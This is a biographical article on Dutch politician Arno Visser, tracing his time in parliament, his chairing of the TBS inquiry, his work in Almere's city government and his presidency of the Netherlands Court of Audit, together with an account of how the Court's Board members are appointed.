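# Arno Visser: from Dutch politics to President of the Netherlands Court of Audit

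## The Netherlands Court of Audit and how its President is chosen

Arno Visser, a former Dutch politician from the liberal People's Party for Freedom and Democracy (VVD), was President of the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) from 15 October 2015 until the end of 2022. The Court is the independent body that checks whether the Dutch central government spends public money lawfully and effectively. Visser had joined its three-member Board on 15 January 2013.

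### What the Court does

Under the Constitution, the Court examines the revenue and expenditure of the State. *Verantwoordingsdag*, a 2023 digital magazine from the Algemene Rekenkamer, explains to general readers what this involves over a year. Auditors check whether ministers followed the law when they collected and spent money. They look at how the ministries operate, including whether officials follow the rules on purchasing and hiring and whether the computer systems are secure. They also examine whether a policy had the effect the minister intended. In 2022, the minister responsible for long-term care paid care organisations €179 million in subsidies to offer training placements, and the Court examined whether the money achieved that.

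If a subsidy does not work, the Court can recommend that the minister stop paying it, but it cannot stop the payments itself. The minister decides, although the House of Representatives (Tweede Kamer, the directly elected chamber of parliament, "the House" for short) can press for a change of course. The Court also passes no political judgement on its findings. Miranda Pirkovski, who directed the annual audit in 2023, went further and said that the Court presents facts and figures without interpreting them. That slightly overstates its restraint, since concluding that a subsidy has failed and ought to end takes some interpretation. The Court's lack of power to decide policy is a firmer limit on its role.

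On Accountability Day (Verantwoordingsdag), the third Wednesday in May, the Minister of Finance presents the ministries' annual reports on the past year to the House, and the President of the Court presents the Court's annual audit reports and gives a speech. Before 2000, the House received these reports only in the autumn. In May 2023 the Court delivered 24 reports, including one on the central government as a whole. That report contains a statement of approval, which the government needs to close the budget year. The House uses the Court's findings when it decides whether to discharge ministers of responsibility for their spending.

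The Court can approve accounts with reservations. In 2022 ministries settled €94.1 billion in advances, and it was uncertain whether €5.6 billion of that, almost 6 per cent, had been spent according to the rules. The Court approved the accounts but attached a critical note and asked the government and parliament to make sure that any similar schemes in future could be checked afterwards.

The Court is a High Council of State, so its independence from the government rests on the Constitution (Court of Audit, 2015). In practice, nobody can order the Court to investigate something or dictate the result. A minister or the House may request an investigation, but the Court decides whether it is a good idea. Ministries can challenge the facts in a report before it is published. The Court publishes its reports on its website, except those on secret matters such as the work of the intelligence services.

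Despite this freedom, the Court does not control the audit system around it. On 4 April 2025 the Minister of Finance decided against a structural solution to strengthen independent audit of the central government's finances. The Court publicly distanced itself from that decision (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2025).

King Willem I founded the Court in its present form in 1814. A three-member Board heads the organisation, which has almost 300 staff and a secretary who manages its daily operations. The law also allows up to three extraordinary members, or *leden in buitengewone dienst* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2024). They are not eligible for the presidency.

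### Filling a seat on the Board

The Dutch government normally makes appointments to national office, and parliament can only hold it to account for them. The Constitution makes three exceptions (Tweede Kamer, 2018). The House of Representatives nominates the members of the Supreme Court and the Court of Audit, and it appoints the National Ombudsman and the deputy ombudsmen itself.

Under Article 77, the government appoints members of the Court of Audit by royal decree, a formal government decision signed by the monarch, and must choose from three people nominated by the House. Members are appointed for life, meaning without a fixed term. They leave at their own request, as Visser did, or on reaching an age set by statute. Otherwise, only the Supreme Court can suspend or dismiss them, and only in cases set out in statute, so a cabinet cannot remove a member because it dislikes an audit.

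The Government Accounts Act (Comptabiliteitswet) sets out the procedure in detail, and two versions of it matter for Visser's career. Article 70 of the 2001 Act governed the 2012 vacancy through which he came to the Court, and required the Court to offer the House six candidates for a seat. The 2016 Act took effect on 1 January 2018, under a decree in the official gazette (Staatsblad, 2017). Its Article 7.1 governed the vacancy he left in 2022 and requires at least four candidates.

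For example, on 30 January 2017, during Visser's presidency, the Algemene Rekenkamer (2017) formally notified the King and the House of a vacancy, because the King had granted Board member Kees Vendrik an honourable discharge from 1 April. After recruitment, the Board settled its recommendation list, a ranked list of candidates for the House, on 24 May, and the Algemene Rekenkamer (2017) sent it with six names. The Court therefore makes the first selection, which matters because the members of parliament who interview candidates do not usually see the longer list of applicants.

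Those interviews fall to the Public Expenditure Committee (*commissie voor de Rijksuitgaven*), which delegates them to a few of its members. In 2015 the group consisted of the chair and four others, who spoke to each of the six people on that year's list, as the commissie voor de Rijksuitgaven (2015) heard from them in a letter. There is a fuller description from 2025, when the Court was looking for an extraordinary member. It comes from a committee letter of 23 April in the Tweede Kamer's *Aanbeveling voor leden van de Algemene Rekenkamer* (2025). Three members of parliament, from the parties D66, PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA, first met the President and another Board member, who explained the Court's list to them. They then interviewed the four candidates one by one. They had drawn up criteria beforehand, among them experience with finance, business economics and accountancy, and they also paid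 attention to whether a candidate could work in a team and act with authority and conviction. (The dates in the letter do not quite fit together. The committee placed the Court's own talks with applicants in March and April 2025, but the list that came out of them on 12 March.)

The group drafts a nomination of three people in order of preference, which may differ from the Court's order. The full committee adopts it and puts it to the House, which usually agrees without a vote. The government can formally appoint any of the three, but the House intends it to appoint the first. The committee said this explicitly in its letter submitting the nomination for Visser's old seat (Tweede Kamer, 2023). The other two names satisfy the Constitution and normally serve little other purpose.

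In the last step, the Minister of the Interior proposes the royal decree. In the 2017 case, the minister did so on 14 July and the King signed it on 19 August. The *Besluit van 19 augustus 2017* (2017) made Ewout Irrgang a member from 1 September. This was just over seven months after the Court's first letter, and the Board had been one member short for five of those months.

### The presidency

The President is chosen in a separate decision, in which the House has no formal part. The government appoints the President by royal decree from among the ordinary members of the Board, on the proposal of the Minister of the Interior. By custom, the Board's members give their views before the minister makes the proposal, as the Public Expenditure Committee pointed out to the Minister of Finance in the Tweede Kamer's *Verzoeken inzake benoemingsprocedure Algemene Rekenkamer* (2023).

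When President Saskia Stuiveling stepped down at the end of May 2015, her seat on the Board and the presidency were filled separately. Francine Giskes, a newcomer, got the seat through the House. Visser, who had been on the Board for more than two years, became President after the Cabinet agreed to the Interior Minister's proposal on 10 July. Both appointments took effect on 15 October, and Vendrik acted as President in the meantime, according to the Court of Audit.

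The government chooses the head of the body that audits it, which looks awkward for an independent auditor, but its choice is narrow. It picks from at most three colleagues who already run the Court together, all of whom the House has nominated at some point, and it cannot dismiss the person it picks.

The committee still wanted more of a say. In the same letter, dated 27 October 2023, it asked the minister to write the custom of consulting the Board into the Act and to require the government to consult the House as well. It also made two requests about ordinary seats. The first was that the Court publish each vacancy with a profile of the person it sought, after consulting the House on the profile. This too was largely existing practice, although the Court had not always drawn up a profile. The second was to lower the minimum length of the recommendation list from four names to three. Since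 the nomination also has three names, nobody on a list of three would face the embarrassment of being left out.

A draft bill from the Ministry of Finance, the *Wijziging van de Comptabiliteitswet 2016 in verband met aanpassing van het begrotingsproces*, would adopt most of the committee's proposals. It is undated but refers to an EU regulation of 29 April 2024, so it must be later than that. It includes the published profile, on which the House could comment, and the list of at least three candidates. The committee wanted the government to hear both the Board and the House before appointing a President, but the draft requires it to hear only the Board. The new rules would not apply to appointments already under way when the law took effect.

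### The change of 2025

The Court's recommendation list and the House's nomination were both public up to and including the 2023 procedure. On 9 May 2023, when the House dealt with Visser's old seat, the Speaker read out all three names, which are recorded in the minutes, Tweede Kamer's *Stemming brief Voordracht van drie kandidaten ter vervulling van een vacature* (2023). The public could therefore see who had applied for one of the most senior posts in Dutch public finance and come second or third.

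The committee concluded that this deterred some of the people it would have liked to see. In a September 2024 letter in the Tweede Kamer's *Aanbeveling voor leden van de Algemene Rekenkamer* (2024), it proposed asking the Council of State whether nominating fewer than three people would breach Article 77. The Council replied on 11 December. The question had apparently broadened by then, because the committee later described it as whether the Constitution allowed the House to make only the first name public, and what alternatives there might be.

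The resulting proposal is dated 17 April 2025 and also appears in the Tweede Kamer's *Aanbeveling voor leden van de Algemene Rekenkamer* (2025). Under it, the House still nominates three people, as Article 77 requires, but in principle publishes only the name of its preferred candidate. The other two names go to the government in a confidential annex to the Speaker's letter. Members of the House can still read all the names beforehand, but at its information desk instead of on the voting list. The secrecy is fairly fragile, because the names on the draft become public if a single member asks for a written vote.

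The committee's reason was that publicity deters applicants, and it added that in the Court's experience this had weakened the field. It gave no figures, which would be hard to collect because people who decide not to apply leave no record. The argument therefore rests mainly on the word of the Court, which does the recruiting and is better placed than most to notice who stays away. The drawback is that outsiders can no longer see whom the House passed over.

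The House adopted the proposal on 22 April 2025 without a recorded vote, according to the minutes in the Tweede Kamer's *Stemming brief Herziening van de benoemingsprocedure voor leden van de Algemene Rekenkamer* (2025). No law required the Court to publish its recommendation list, and the four names it had sent the House in March for the extraordinary seat were already confidential. On 13 May the House settled the nomination for that seat, the first under the new rules. The minutes, the Tweede Kamer's *Stemming brief Voordracht ter vervulling van een vacature* (2025), do not name any candidate.

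## Education, parliament and the city government of Almere, up to 2012

Visser studied literature at the University of Groningen. The biographical note to his essay *Er is te veel, niet te weinig informatie* (2021) gives his subject as *algemene literatuurwetenschap*, which the Netherlands Court of Audit translated as theoretical and comparative literature in its notice of his appointment to the Board. Neither source gives the dates of his studies. His age in the 2021 note and in an earlier interview, Scheer (2016), *Je moet weten of de overheid geld vermorst*, puts his birth in the first half of 1966, so he was probably a student in the second half of the 1980s.

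His first jobs are also hard to date. According to Scheer, he worked as a consultant for the United Nations and for KPMG, the accountancy and advisory firm, then as a press officer for the VVD group in the House and as political adviser to Hans Dijkstal. The Court's notice lists the same jobs in the same order but does not name the UN or KPMG. Neither source describes the consultancy work, and his work for KPMG may not have involved auditing.

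In the last of these posts, Visser was adviser to the Minister of the Interior according to the Court's notice, and to the deputy prime minister according to Scheer's interview. Both descriptions fit, because Dijkstal held the two offices at the same time in the first cabinet of Prime Minister Wim Kok, from 1994 to 1998. Dijkstal signed a decree as Minister of the Interior on 3 February 1995, according to the official gazette, Staatscourant (1995). Visser must have held the post between 1994 and 1998, but how long he held it is unknown.

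In a 2008 lecture on his parliamentary work, *TBS, vandaag over gisteren en morgen*, Visser credited Dijkstal and Frits Bolkestein, who led the VVD for most of the 1990s, with teaching him that politics is mastery of both form and content. He took this to mean that a politician has to study procedure as closely as the subject.

### Member of the House, 2003 to 2006

Visser entered the Tweede Kamer on 3 June 2003, according to the Speaker's farewell to departing members in its minutes for 29 November 2006. The members elected that January had taken their seats four months earlier, so he must have filled a vacancy. He spoke for the VVD on asylum and migration, and on higher education and science. Visser summed up this portfolio as asylum seekers' centres and universities, though he also travelled for it to a rocket launch in Kazakhstan and to refugee camps in Afghanistan.

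Migration was the harder of the two subjects, as the Speaker remarked, and it is the one on which Visser appears most often in the parliamentary papers. In June 2004 the House debated a government paper on people living in the Netherlands illegally. In *Motie van het lid Visser c.s.*, Visser (2004) blamed nuisance in big-city neighbourhoods on slum landlords who let rooms to large numbers of illegal residents, often in wretched conditions and purely for profit. He argued that this was against the public interest, partly because it hindered enforcement of the Aliens Act.

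A second motion from the same debate went further. The authorities could declare a foreigner "undesirable", which made it a crime for that person to stay in the country. They mostly did this to people who had repeatedly broken the law or who endangered public order. On 1 July 2004, Van Fessem, Visser and Nawijn (2004), in *Gewijzigde motie van het lid Van Fessem c.s.*, asked the government to make the declaration standard for anyone found living in the country illegally after an earlier order to leave, and to change the Aliens Act accordingly. People whose only offence was staying in the country could then have been prosecuted. The House adopted the motion, as the minister acknowledged in a letter among the papers of the Tweede Kamer, where he also answered a question about these declarations that Visser had asked in committee on 29 June.

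Visser was concerned with how long asylum seekers waited for decisions as well as with getting people out. After a committee meeting on 30 June 2005, the House debated the Return project, which dealt with some 26,000 asylum seekers who had come under the previous Aliens Act. About 10,000 files were finished. The minutes of the Tweede Kamer record a motion that Boris Dittrich of the liberal party D66 tabled with Van Fessem and Visser. It asked the government to find out whether the immigration service and the courts could finish the rest by mid-2006. One of its arguments was that every day of waiting left asylum seekers uncertain about their future. It also suggested hiring temporary staff to speed up the work without making it careless.

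Visser's interest in procedure showed at a committee meeting on European asylum policy in late 2004. The Dutch parliament had a right of consent in this field, so it had to approve certain EU decisions before a Dutch minister could agree to them. According to a summary from the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch Senate, Visser pointed out that this right would last until at least 1 April 2005, while the EU governments still had to decide on a change in how they took such decisions.

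During these years he was also a member of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), where members of national parliaments meet in Strasbourg. The Assembly's register lists him as a representative of the Netherlands from 23 November 2004 to 28 July 2005.

### The inquiry into secure psychiatric treatment

Visser's largest piece of work in parliament, an inquiry into the treatment of offenders with mental disorders, was outside both his subjects. Under *terbeschikkingstelling*, or TBS, a Dutch court can send such offenders to a secure clinic for treatment. Between 2003 and 2005, several patients escaped and committed very serious crimes. After motions of no confidence in the Minister of Justice failed, the VVD and the Labour Party (PvdA) pushed for a parliamentary inquiry into the whole system. The House gave a temporary committee its mandate on 13 October 2005, and Visser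 became its chair.

Visser was an immigration spokesman, and choosing him to lead the TBS inquiry fitted usual practice. He explained that parties usually keep their spokesmen on a subject off an inquiry into it, because they would otherwise be examining their own part in events. Photographs in the committee's report, the Tweede Kamer's *Parlementair onderzoek TBS* (2006), show him with fellow members Nebahat Albayrak, Ciska Joldersma and Krista van Velzen.

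The committee had to establish how the system worked, what could be learned from the escapes and from other countries, and what needed to change. Its members visited every TBS clinic in the Netherlands and travelled to Germany and the United Kingdom. They held televised public hearings, but spoke to victims' relatives in private to spare them the cameras. Because members of parliament had helped inflame the debate after each incident, the committee also asked an advisory council to look into the role of the media.

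Its main finding was that people in the system each acted in anticipation of what the next would do. Under public pressure, the minister became more reluctant to approve leave for patients. Clinics saw this, feared for their reputation and asked for leave or release less often. Because leave had become part of the treatment, patients stayed longer. Defence lawyers then tried to keep their clients out of TBS, since it looked like detention without end. Prosecutors and judges adjusted their decisions too. According to Visser, the report's title, which translates as "today about yesterday and tomorrow", referred to this habit. The committee's foreword in the Tweede Kamer's *Tbs, vandaag over gisteren en morgen* gives a plainer explanation, that people in the sector must judge the future on the basis of the past.

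The committee made 17 recommendations, with patients' return to society as the common goal. It first proposed allowing conditional release to last up to nine years, with better supervision. It then made proposals on treatment in the clinics, on admission and on the system as a whole, including a more professional way of deciding on leave.

The committee delivered its report on schedule on 16 May 2006, but hardly anyone noticed. The evening before, news had broken that Ayaan Hirsi Ali, a well-known VVD member of the House, was leaving after the immigration minister questioned her Dutch nationality. The television programme *NOVA* never broadcast an item it had recorded with the committee in a clinic. When people asked Visser about that day, he usually replied that the committee had set out to take the hype out of TBS and had succeeded.

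Visser remembered the reactions that did come as almost uniformly positive. He was judging his own work, but documents from the time largely support this. The Raad voor de rechtspraak's *Kabinetsstandpunt inzake het Rapport van de tijdelijke kamercommissie onderzoek TBS* (2006), a letter from the council that represents the courts, called the report careful but noted that there had been little time to consult the judges. In the Ministerie van Justitie's *Parlementair onderzoek TBS* (2006), Justice Minister Piet Hein Donner praised the report's thorough analysis. He also read the recommendations mainly as encouragement to continue on the course he had already set, a convenient reading for a minister who had been under attack over the escapes. Joost Eerdmans of the right-wing LPF noticed this and opened his contribution to the debate in the Tweede Kamer by saying he could see why the minister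 was very happy with the report, though he still called it a solid study.

Donner told the Tweede Kamer that the report was a good and usable basis for developing the system and that the cabinet saw no need for another inquiry. On 10 October 2006 he sent the House a plan of action, the Ministerie van Justitie's *Tenuitvoerlegging van de tbs-maatregel* (2006). Visser maintained that the House and the cabinet accepted all 17 recommendations, and that a good deal of extra money came with them. In the following parliamentary year a state secretary defended a bill in the Tweede Kamer as the first recommendation of the "Visser committee" put into practice.

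This was also the closest Visser came in parliament to the work he would later do at the Court, since the inquiry tested an existing policy against what happened in the clinics. (A footnote to his lecture promotes the committee to a *parlementaire enquête*, the House's heaviest form of investigation. The House's own papers call it a *parlementair onderzoek*, which is a lighter one.)

### Almere, 2008 to early 2013

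Visser was one of 70 members who left the House at the end of November 2006. It is unclear what he did between then and 2008, when he became an alderman in Almere, a city east of Amsterdam. The Court's notice, Scheer's interview and the 2021 note mention no job in that period, and a note to the 2008 lecture introduces him only as a former member of parliament and chair of the TBS committee.

Visser served in Almere's city government until he moved to the Court of Audit in January 2013, and his portfolio included finance. The biographical summaries do not list his other responsibilities or any of his budgets or decisions.

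In 2016 Visser told Scheer that, even as alderman for finance, he had found it strange that businesses feared arbitrary treatment if municipalities could raise more of their own taxes. He said the municipal property tax, usually the one at issue, was trivial compared with other taxes. He expected municipalities to listen to local businesses more seriously once the two sides had real dealings with each other, and said anyone who disagreed with the municipality could go and tell it so. He had received such visits himself, but he gave no example from Almere.

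### Jansen's allegation and apology

After Visser became President of the Court of Audit, an accusation that he had obstructed a local inquiry in Almere put him in an awkward position. Chris Jansen, who chaired the city's audit office, had publicly called Visser's role in an IT inquiry dubious. Jansen said that Visser had refused to cooperate and that senior officials had put him under pressure.

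Jansen had confused two inquiries that were running at the same time. Visser had declined to take part in the second one because he saw no role for himself in it. Gemeente.nu, a news site on local government, reported that Jansen apologised for the impression he had created. He admitted that he had not had the full picture and said that he would otherwise have kept quiet or chosen other words. By then the affair had put Jansen's own position at risk.

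The report is undated, but it describes Visser as the current head of the national audit office, a post he took up on 15 October 2015, according to the Court of Audit's announcement. Jansen was chair in Almere from 2014 to 2016, according to the Staten-Generaal's *Curriculum Vitae* (2024). The apology therefore most likely came between October 2015 and the end of 2016, and the allegation earlier in the same calendar year.

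Jansen was also a city politician. He had sat on the council since 2010 for the PVV, Geert Wilders's radical-right party, including more than two years while Visser was an alderman. He kept his seat while he chaired the audit office. Nothing suggests that he mixed up the inquiries on purpose, but a sitting politician who accuses a former alderman of another party is open to that suspicion.

Gemeente.nu did not identify the IT inquiry. The best-known candidate is the audit office's investigation of Almere's change of IT supplier from Atos to Fujitsu. The trade magazine Computable reported, apparently in the spring of 2014, that councillor Nico van Duijn had called for an inquiry into the city's IT. The audit office later found that the changeover had taken 19 months longer than the planned six and cost €3.7 million more than its €3.4 million budget.

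If Jansen meant this inquiry, Visser could have been a useful witness to the project's preparations, which took place while he was in the city government, but hardly to the rest. Computable gave two dates for the contract with Fujitsu, December 2012 and mid-January 2013, and Visser took his oath at the Court on 15 January. The city's worst failures to keep the council informed came later. According to Computable's summary of the audit office's findings, the council received wrong information about the project's financial risks in July 2013 and again with the 2014 budget. Neither Computable article mentioned Visser.

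Jansen's apology clears Visser of the charge that he obstructed the IT inquiry. Visser did stay out of the other inquiry, and the only published reason is that he saw no role for himself in it. Nobody can judge whether a former alderman for finance was right to think so without knowing what that inquiry was about.

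## Appointment to the Board and years as President, 2012 to 2022

### Gerrit de Jong's seat

On 23 October 2012, the Court's Board drew up a list of recommended successors to Gerrit de Jong, who retired from the Board on 1 December. It put Visser, then still an alderman in Almere, first. Three days later, the Algemene Rekenkamer (2012) named the other five candidates in a letter to the House: professors from Maastricht and Rotterdam, the most senior civil servant at the Ministry of Health, a mayor of Hengelo who had just stepped down, and the director of the Christian Democrats' research institute. The Court did not explain the ranking in the letter. Members of the House could read the candidates' CVs in confidence, but the House was to destroy them afterwards, so it is hard to know why the Board ranked Visser first.

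The Tweede Kamer's *Aanbeveling voor een lid van de Algemene Rekenkamer* (2012) lists what the Public Expenditure Committee looked for when its chair and five members interviewed all six candidates. They wanted experience in public administration and in dealing with political forces, international experience, a view on managing information, and a feel for new methods of research and communication. A candidate should also have done research and run a large civil service organisation, and be able to work in a team while remaining independent. The committee did not mention accountancy or finance, which it would include in 2025. Visser had run a city's finances, but his degree was in literature, and the 2012 profile suited a former politician better than the later one would have.

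On 22 November the committee unanimously proposed Visser. It moved the Ministry of Health civil servant G.H.O. van Maanen from fourth place to second, kept the Rotterdam professor R.J. van der Veen third, and dropped the Court's second choice. The minutes in the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen Vacature Algemene Rekenkamer* (2012) record that the House agreed five days later without a written ballot. According to the Netherlands Court of Audit, the cabinet agreed on 21 December and the Queen swore Visser in on 15 January 2013, twelve weeks after the date of the Court's list.

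### Two decisions in 2015

Saskia Stuiveling joined the Board in 1984 and became its first female President on 1 May 1999. When she retired in 2015, the House filled her seat on the Board and the cabinet separately chose the next President.

Visser and his fellow Board member Kees Vendrik explained the Court's list for the seat to the committee's working group, as Stuiveling had done when Visser was a candidate. On 2 June the committee unanimously proposed Francine Giskes, ahead of E.M. Sent and A. Roelvink-Verhoeff, according to its letter in the Tweede Kamer's papers. The House adopted the nomination a week later, as the Tweede Kamer's *Stemming brief Vacature college van de Algemene Rekenkamer* (2015) shows.

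The cabinet chose Visser as President on 10 July, at its last meeting before the summer recess. DutchNews' *Arno Visser named president of national audit office* noted that Visser, a VVD member, was succeeding a Labour Party member. Vendrik, the acting President, had served on the Board about two years longer than Visser, but the Court of Audit did not explain in its announcement why the cabinet preferred Visser.

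Visser took office in October 2015 as the Court's 23rd President, shortly before the start of the 2016–2020 strategy that shaped his first years. The post gave him a public platform but limited power. *Verslag 2017*, the Algemene Rekenkamer's annual report for that year, explains that neither the President nor any other member can take decisions alone. The Court's audits are the work of the whole Board, so Visser's own views are easier to find in his interviews and essays.

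### Plans and results

The new strategy was titled *Inzicht als basis voor vertrouwen* (insight as a basis for trust). Visser explained the problem behind it to Computable (2016). The central government took in about €260 billion a year. Some 40 per cent went to agencies and other bodies with statutory tasks, from the land registry to the universities, and the rest could end up anywhere from hospitals to municipalities. The Court could follow the money only until it left The Hague, and no single body could say what happened to all of it after that. In many cases, he said, a finding that spending was lawful meant only that the right amount had reached the right account.

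Visser wanted public bodies to keep their figures in the same way, but he did not want more powers for the Court. He gave the compact disc as an example, because it worked for makers and users once Philips and Sony had agreed on a standard. He also opposed simply asking for more reports. When municipalities took over tasks with a budget of €11 billion, some in the House wanted to earmark the money and have municipalities account for exactly how they used it. Visser advised against this because municipalities were supposed to make their own choices. He asked whether anyone wanted to spend 24 per cent of the €11 billion on checks, but did not say where that percentage came from.

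On his first Accountability Day as President, in May 2016, Visser singled out IT problems at the tax office, poorly maintained military equipment and the justice ministry, according to DutchNews' *Audit office criticises tax office, armed forces and justice ministry* (2016). Eight days later, in the interview with Scheer, he complained more generally that politicians care much more about making plans than carrying them out. He said this is why the presentation of the budget in September gets far more attention than the accounts in May. He saw the same problem when ministries merged agencies, with plans that counted on savings from the first day, often without a business plan or a timetable.

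The tax service was his main example. Parts of its computer system were 30 years old and did not connect with each other, and only a few people could still maintain them. The government had saved money on upkeep and modernisation. Visser thought this limited parliament's basic democratic right to decide every year what to tax and at what rate, because it now had to ask whether the tax service could cope with each change, however sensible. He recommended a pause for reflection and ruled out a major tax reform by 1 January 2018. Some agencies were considering giving up on IT investment because so many projects went wrong, and he warned that this was just as risky.

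His other example was the Betuwe line, a freight railway. The Court had calculated that operating the line had so far cost about €250 million more than expected, separate from the overruns in building it. The House had heard only that costs were "significantly" higher, although exact figures existed. Visser partly blamed the complicated route the money took from the ministry to the rail manager ProRail and on to other companies. He thought members of the House could have asked more questions, but accepted that few of them had been there long enough to know the history.

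In 2017 he warned that when nobody knows the results of a policy, a few incidents at schools or municipalities could lead politicians to overturn the whole policy, much as the escapes had threatened to do with TBS. "Fact-free politics is the enemy of good accountability," he said in the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Accountability audit*.

At that time more than 99 per cent of spending followed the rules, so he could treat its lawfulness as almost settled. But on his last Accountability Day, in May 2022, the Court reported that the government could not properly account for €15.5 billion of the previous year's spending, or 5 per cent of the budget, according to DutchNews' *€15.5 billion in government spending is ‘not properly accounted for’* (2022). The Court called this worrying.

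### The New Year essays

From January 2017, Visser wrote long New Year essays for the weekly magazine *Elsevier*, later called *EW*. The first, *The Great Disappearing Act* (Netherlands Court of Audit), was about how hard it was to tell whether the government spent taxes wisely. The magazine came to treat the essays as a tradition, which his successor, Duisenberg, continued with *Zo maak je van verantwoording afleggen een feestje* (2024).

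In the second essay, *Better accounts better democracy*, Visser (2018) objected that Dutch ministries mainly record the money they receive, spend and commit to spend each year. If the Ministry of Defence buys 37 fighter aircraft, the cost appears only in that year's accounts, although the aircraft may fly for decades. Under accrual accounting, which companies use, the ministry would spread the cost over the aircraft's working life and state what they were worth. Members of parliament could then see what the aircraft cost each year and whether they were wearing out faster than planned. Visser partly blamed poor bookkeeping for the backlog in road and waterway maintenance. The responsible agency had twice in ten years run up deficits of billions that the official figures did not show.

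Much of the essay is about the seventeenth century, when the mathematician Simon Stevin taught Prince Maurice double-entry bookkeeping and the Dutch admiralties used it to track their weapons. An Austrian colleague had told Visser that the Netherlands had since fallen behind. The central government already required provinces and municipalities to use accrual accounting but did not use it itself.

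Visser was not neutral here. The Court and Finance Minister Jeroen Dijsselbloem had together set up the committee that recommended a gradual change, and Visser wrote after Dijsselbloem had left the decision to the next government. One difficulty with the proposal is that motorways and used frigates are rarely sold, so their values in the accounts would be partly estimates, which ministries would have to defend along with their spending.

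Visser (2019) turned to tax breaks in *Politiek, bevrijd ons uit fiscale detentie!* (politicians, free us from fiscal detention). The Court had counted 72 special tax schemes in 1998 and at least 213 in 2017. It could estimate the cost of only 113 of them, which came to €97.6 billion, about half of what people and businesses paid in taxes and national insurance in 2016. Tax breaks for cleaner cars cost about €5 billion in revenue from 2007 to 2013, or €1,000 for every tonne of carbon dioxide saved. Some schemes were more popular than planned. The government expected a wider exemption for gifts towards a home to cost €100 million, but it cost more than €1 billion.

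The figures are good evidence that the government knew too little about these schemes, but they do not prove that most of them failed. Visser wrote that fewer than half of the 79 schemes that ministries had to evaluate were known to work. Ministries had evaluated 58 of them and judged 33 positively, more than half of those evaluated. The rise from 72 schemes to 213 is also less certain than it looks because, as Visser said, experts did not agree on what to count.

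In his fifth essay, in January 2021, Visser reversed the opening of *Anna Karenina* to argue that unhappy political affairs are all unhappy in the same way. He reviewed three decades of parliamentary inquiries, from a failed passport project in the 1980s to the childcare benefits scandal, and repeatedly found unclear responsibilities, rushed plans and warnings that nobody acted on. The information was there, he argued, but people did not read it. He included his own TBS inquiry among the examples. Most members of the House had recognised its criticism of parliament and promised to do better, but new spokesmen arrived after the election and were soon holding the same debate again. He had described the inquiry's influence more positively in his 2008 lecture.

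New members of parliament get no time to learn the job, so in November 2020 Visser asked a parliamentary committee how parties judge expertise when they draw up their candidate lists. The pattern he described, of rushed plans and unclear responsibilities, is less conclusive than he made it sound, because parliament holds inquiries into policies that have gone wrong. Successful projects may have had the same problems without anyone investigating them.

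In 2016 the Court ended a series of reports on EU spending after the fourteenth edition had attracted little interest from parliament or the press (Algemene Rekenkamer, *Verslag 2016*, 2017). That lack of interest may help explain why Visser cared so much about how auditors write. In his farewell speech in December 2022, he said that an audit report, like a painting or a novel, is about the real world without being the real world, and should make people think (Netherlands Court of Audit, *Farewell to Arno Visser*, 2022).

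### The reorganisation

Visser's largest task inside the Court was a reorganisation prompted by budget cuts. The cabinets of Prime Minister Mark Rutte, a fellow VVD member, had already cut the Court's budget when they added another cut that would reach €1.2 million in 2018. Together the cuts came to just over €3 million a year, almost 11 per cent of the original 2017 budget. On 21 September 2016 the Court told parliament that this was irresponsible (*niet verantwoord*). Parliament approved the additional cut anyway, and the Court announced the reorganisation in October.

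The Board reorganised the Court of Audit partly to meet a budget cut and partly because it wanted a flatter organisation with more specialists. It had been trying out new ways of working since 2015. It decided to reduce the permanent staff from about 269 full-time posts to 229. Part of the savings went towards the budget cut, and the rest paid for higher-grade jobs and outside experts. The new structure started on 1 July 2017. It removed the middle managers from the research departments and allowed researchers to lead projects and reach salaries that only managers had earned before.

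Too many people left. At the end of 2017 the Court had the equivalent of 210 full-time staff, 19 below its own target, and the fall was steepest among those aged 25 to 34. In his foreword to the annual report, Visser admitted that more people had gone than was necessary or desirable, and that not all of them had chosen the moment themselves. The Court also published less that year. He had expected this, and the Board had timed the reorganisation for the elections and the long cabinet formation, when the Court usually publishes little. (Visser wrote that 64 of the 269 employees had left. The Algemene Rekenkamer explains further on that 42 had gone by the end of the year and 22 were still to go.)

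There is little direct evidence of what the staff thought. The works council, which represents them, worked with a second staff body to prevent compulsory departures. They persuaded the Board to accept more people than posts for a time, and to offer up to 36 months' special leave to those who left voluntarily. The council itself proposed one austerity measure, a complete hiring freeze, in 2016, but it disagreed with the Court's secretary about how to help people find other work. The Court received no formal complaints about integrity or improper behaviour in 2016 or 2017. Sick leave rose from 3.4 to 4.0 per cent in 2017, which the Court attributed to two waves of flu. All of this comes from the Court's own annual reports, where unhappy employees would not normally express their views.

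When Visser announced his resignation in 2022, Board member Ewout Irrgang, speaking also for Barbara Joziasse, praised him for leading the Court through "a difficult reorganisation" and making it more flexible and data-driven (Netherlands Court of Audit, 2022). This was a compliment to a departing colleague, and neither Irrgang nor Joziasse was on the Board when it decided to reorganise. Irrgang joined two months after the new structure started, and Joziasse joined later. The secretary, who negotiated with the works council, also deserves part of the credit. The reduction in staff did not last, and the Court now has more staff than before the reorganisation.

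### Audits of government algorithms

The Court's growing interest in data led to two audits of the algorithms that government bodies use. For the first, in January 2021, it looked at 86 algorithms (Computable). It found none that carried out policy without human involvement, but concluded that the government paid too little attention to citizens' interests (Netherlands Court of Audit, 2021). It also developed a set of requirements covering responsibility, data, privacy, IT security and ethics. In May 2022 it applied them to nine algorithms, of which three met all the basic requirements and six did not (Netherlands Court of Audit, *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022). The police did not check for bias in a system that predicts where crime is likely, and the office responsible for identity data could not verify for itself that its software judged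 passport photographs correctly. The Court chose the nine through a risk analysis, so the result cannot be generalised to all government algorithms. Visser signed the two-sentence letter that sent the 2022 report to the House, but it contains no opinion (Algemene Rekenkamer, *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)*, 2022), and the Court did not quote him in its announcement of either audit. Irrgang, by then Vice-President, explained the Court's thinking at a conference in November 2021 (*Speech Ewout Irrgang, Vice-President Netherlands Court of Audit*).

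## Resignation, successor and move to the construction industry

On 2 November 2022, Visser announced that he was resigning as President of the Netherlands Court of Audit and leaving its Board. He was 56 and had been at the Court for almost ten years. In the Court's announcement, he said that it was time for a new challenge and that he wanted to apply his energy and experience to the great problems facing the country. He also said that he would chair Bouwend Nederland, the trade association of Dutch building and infrastructure companies, which he called "a concrete undertaking".

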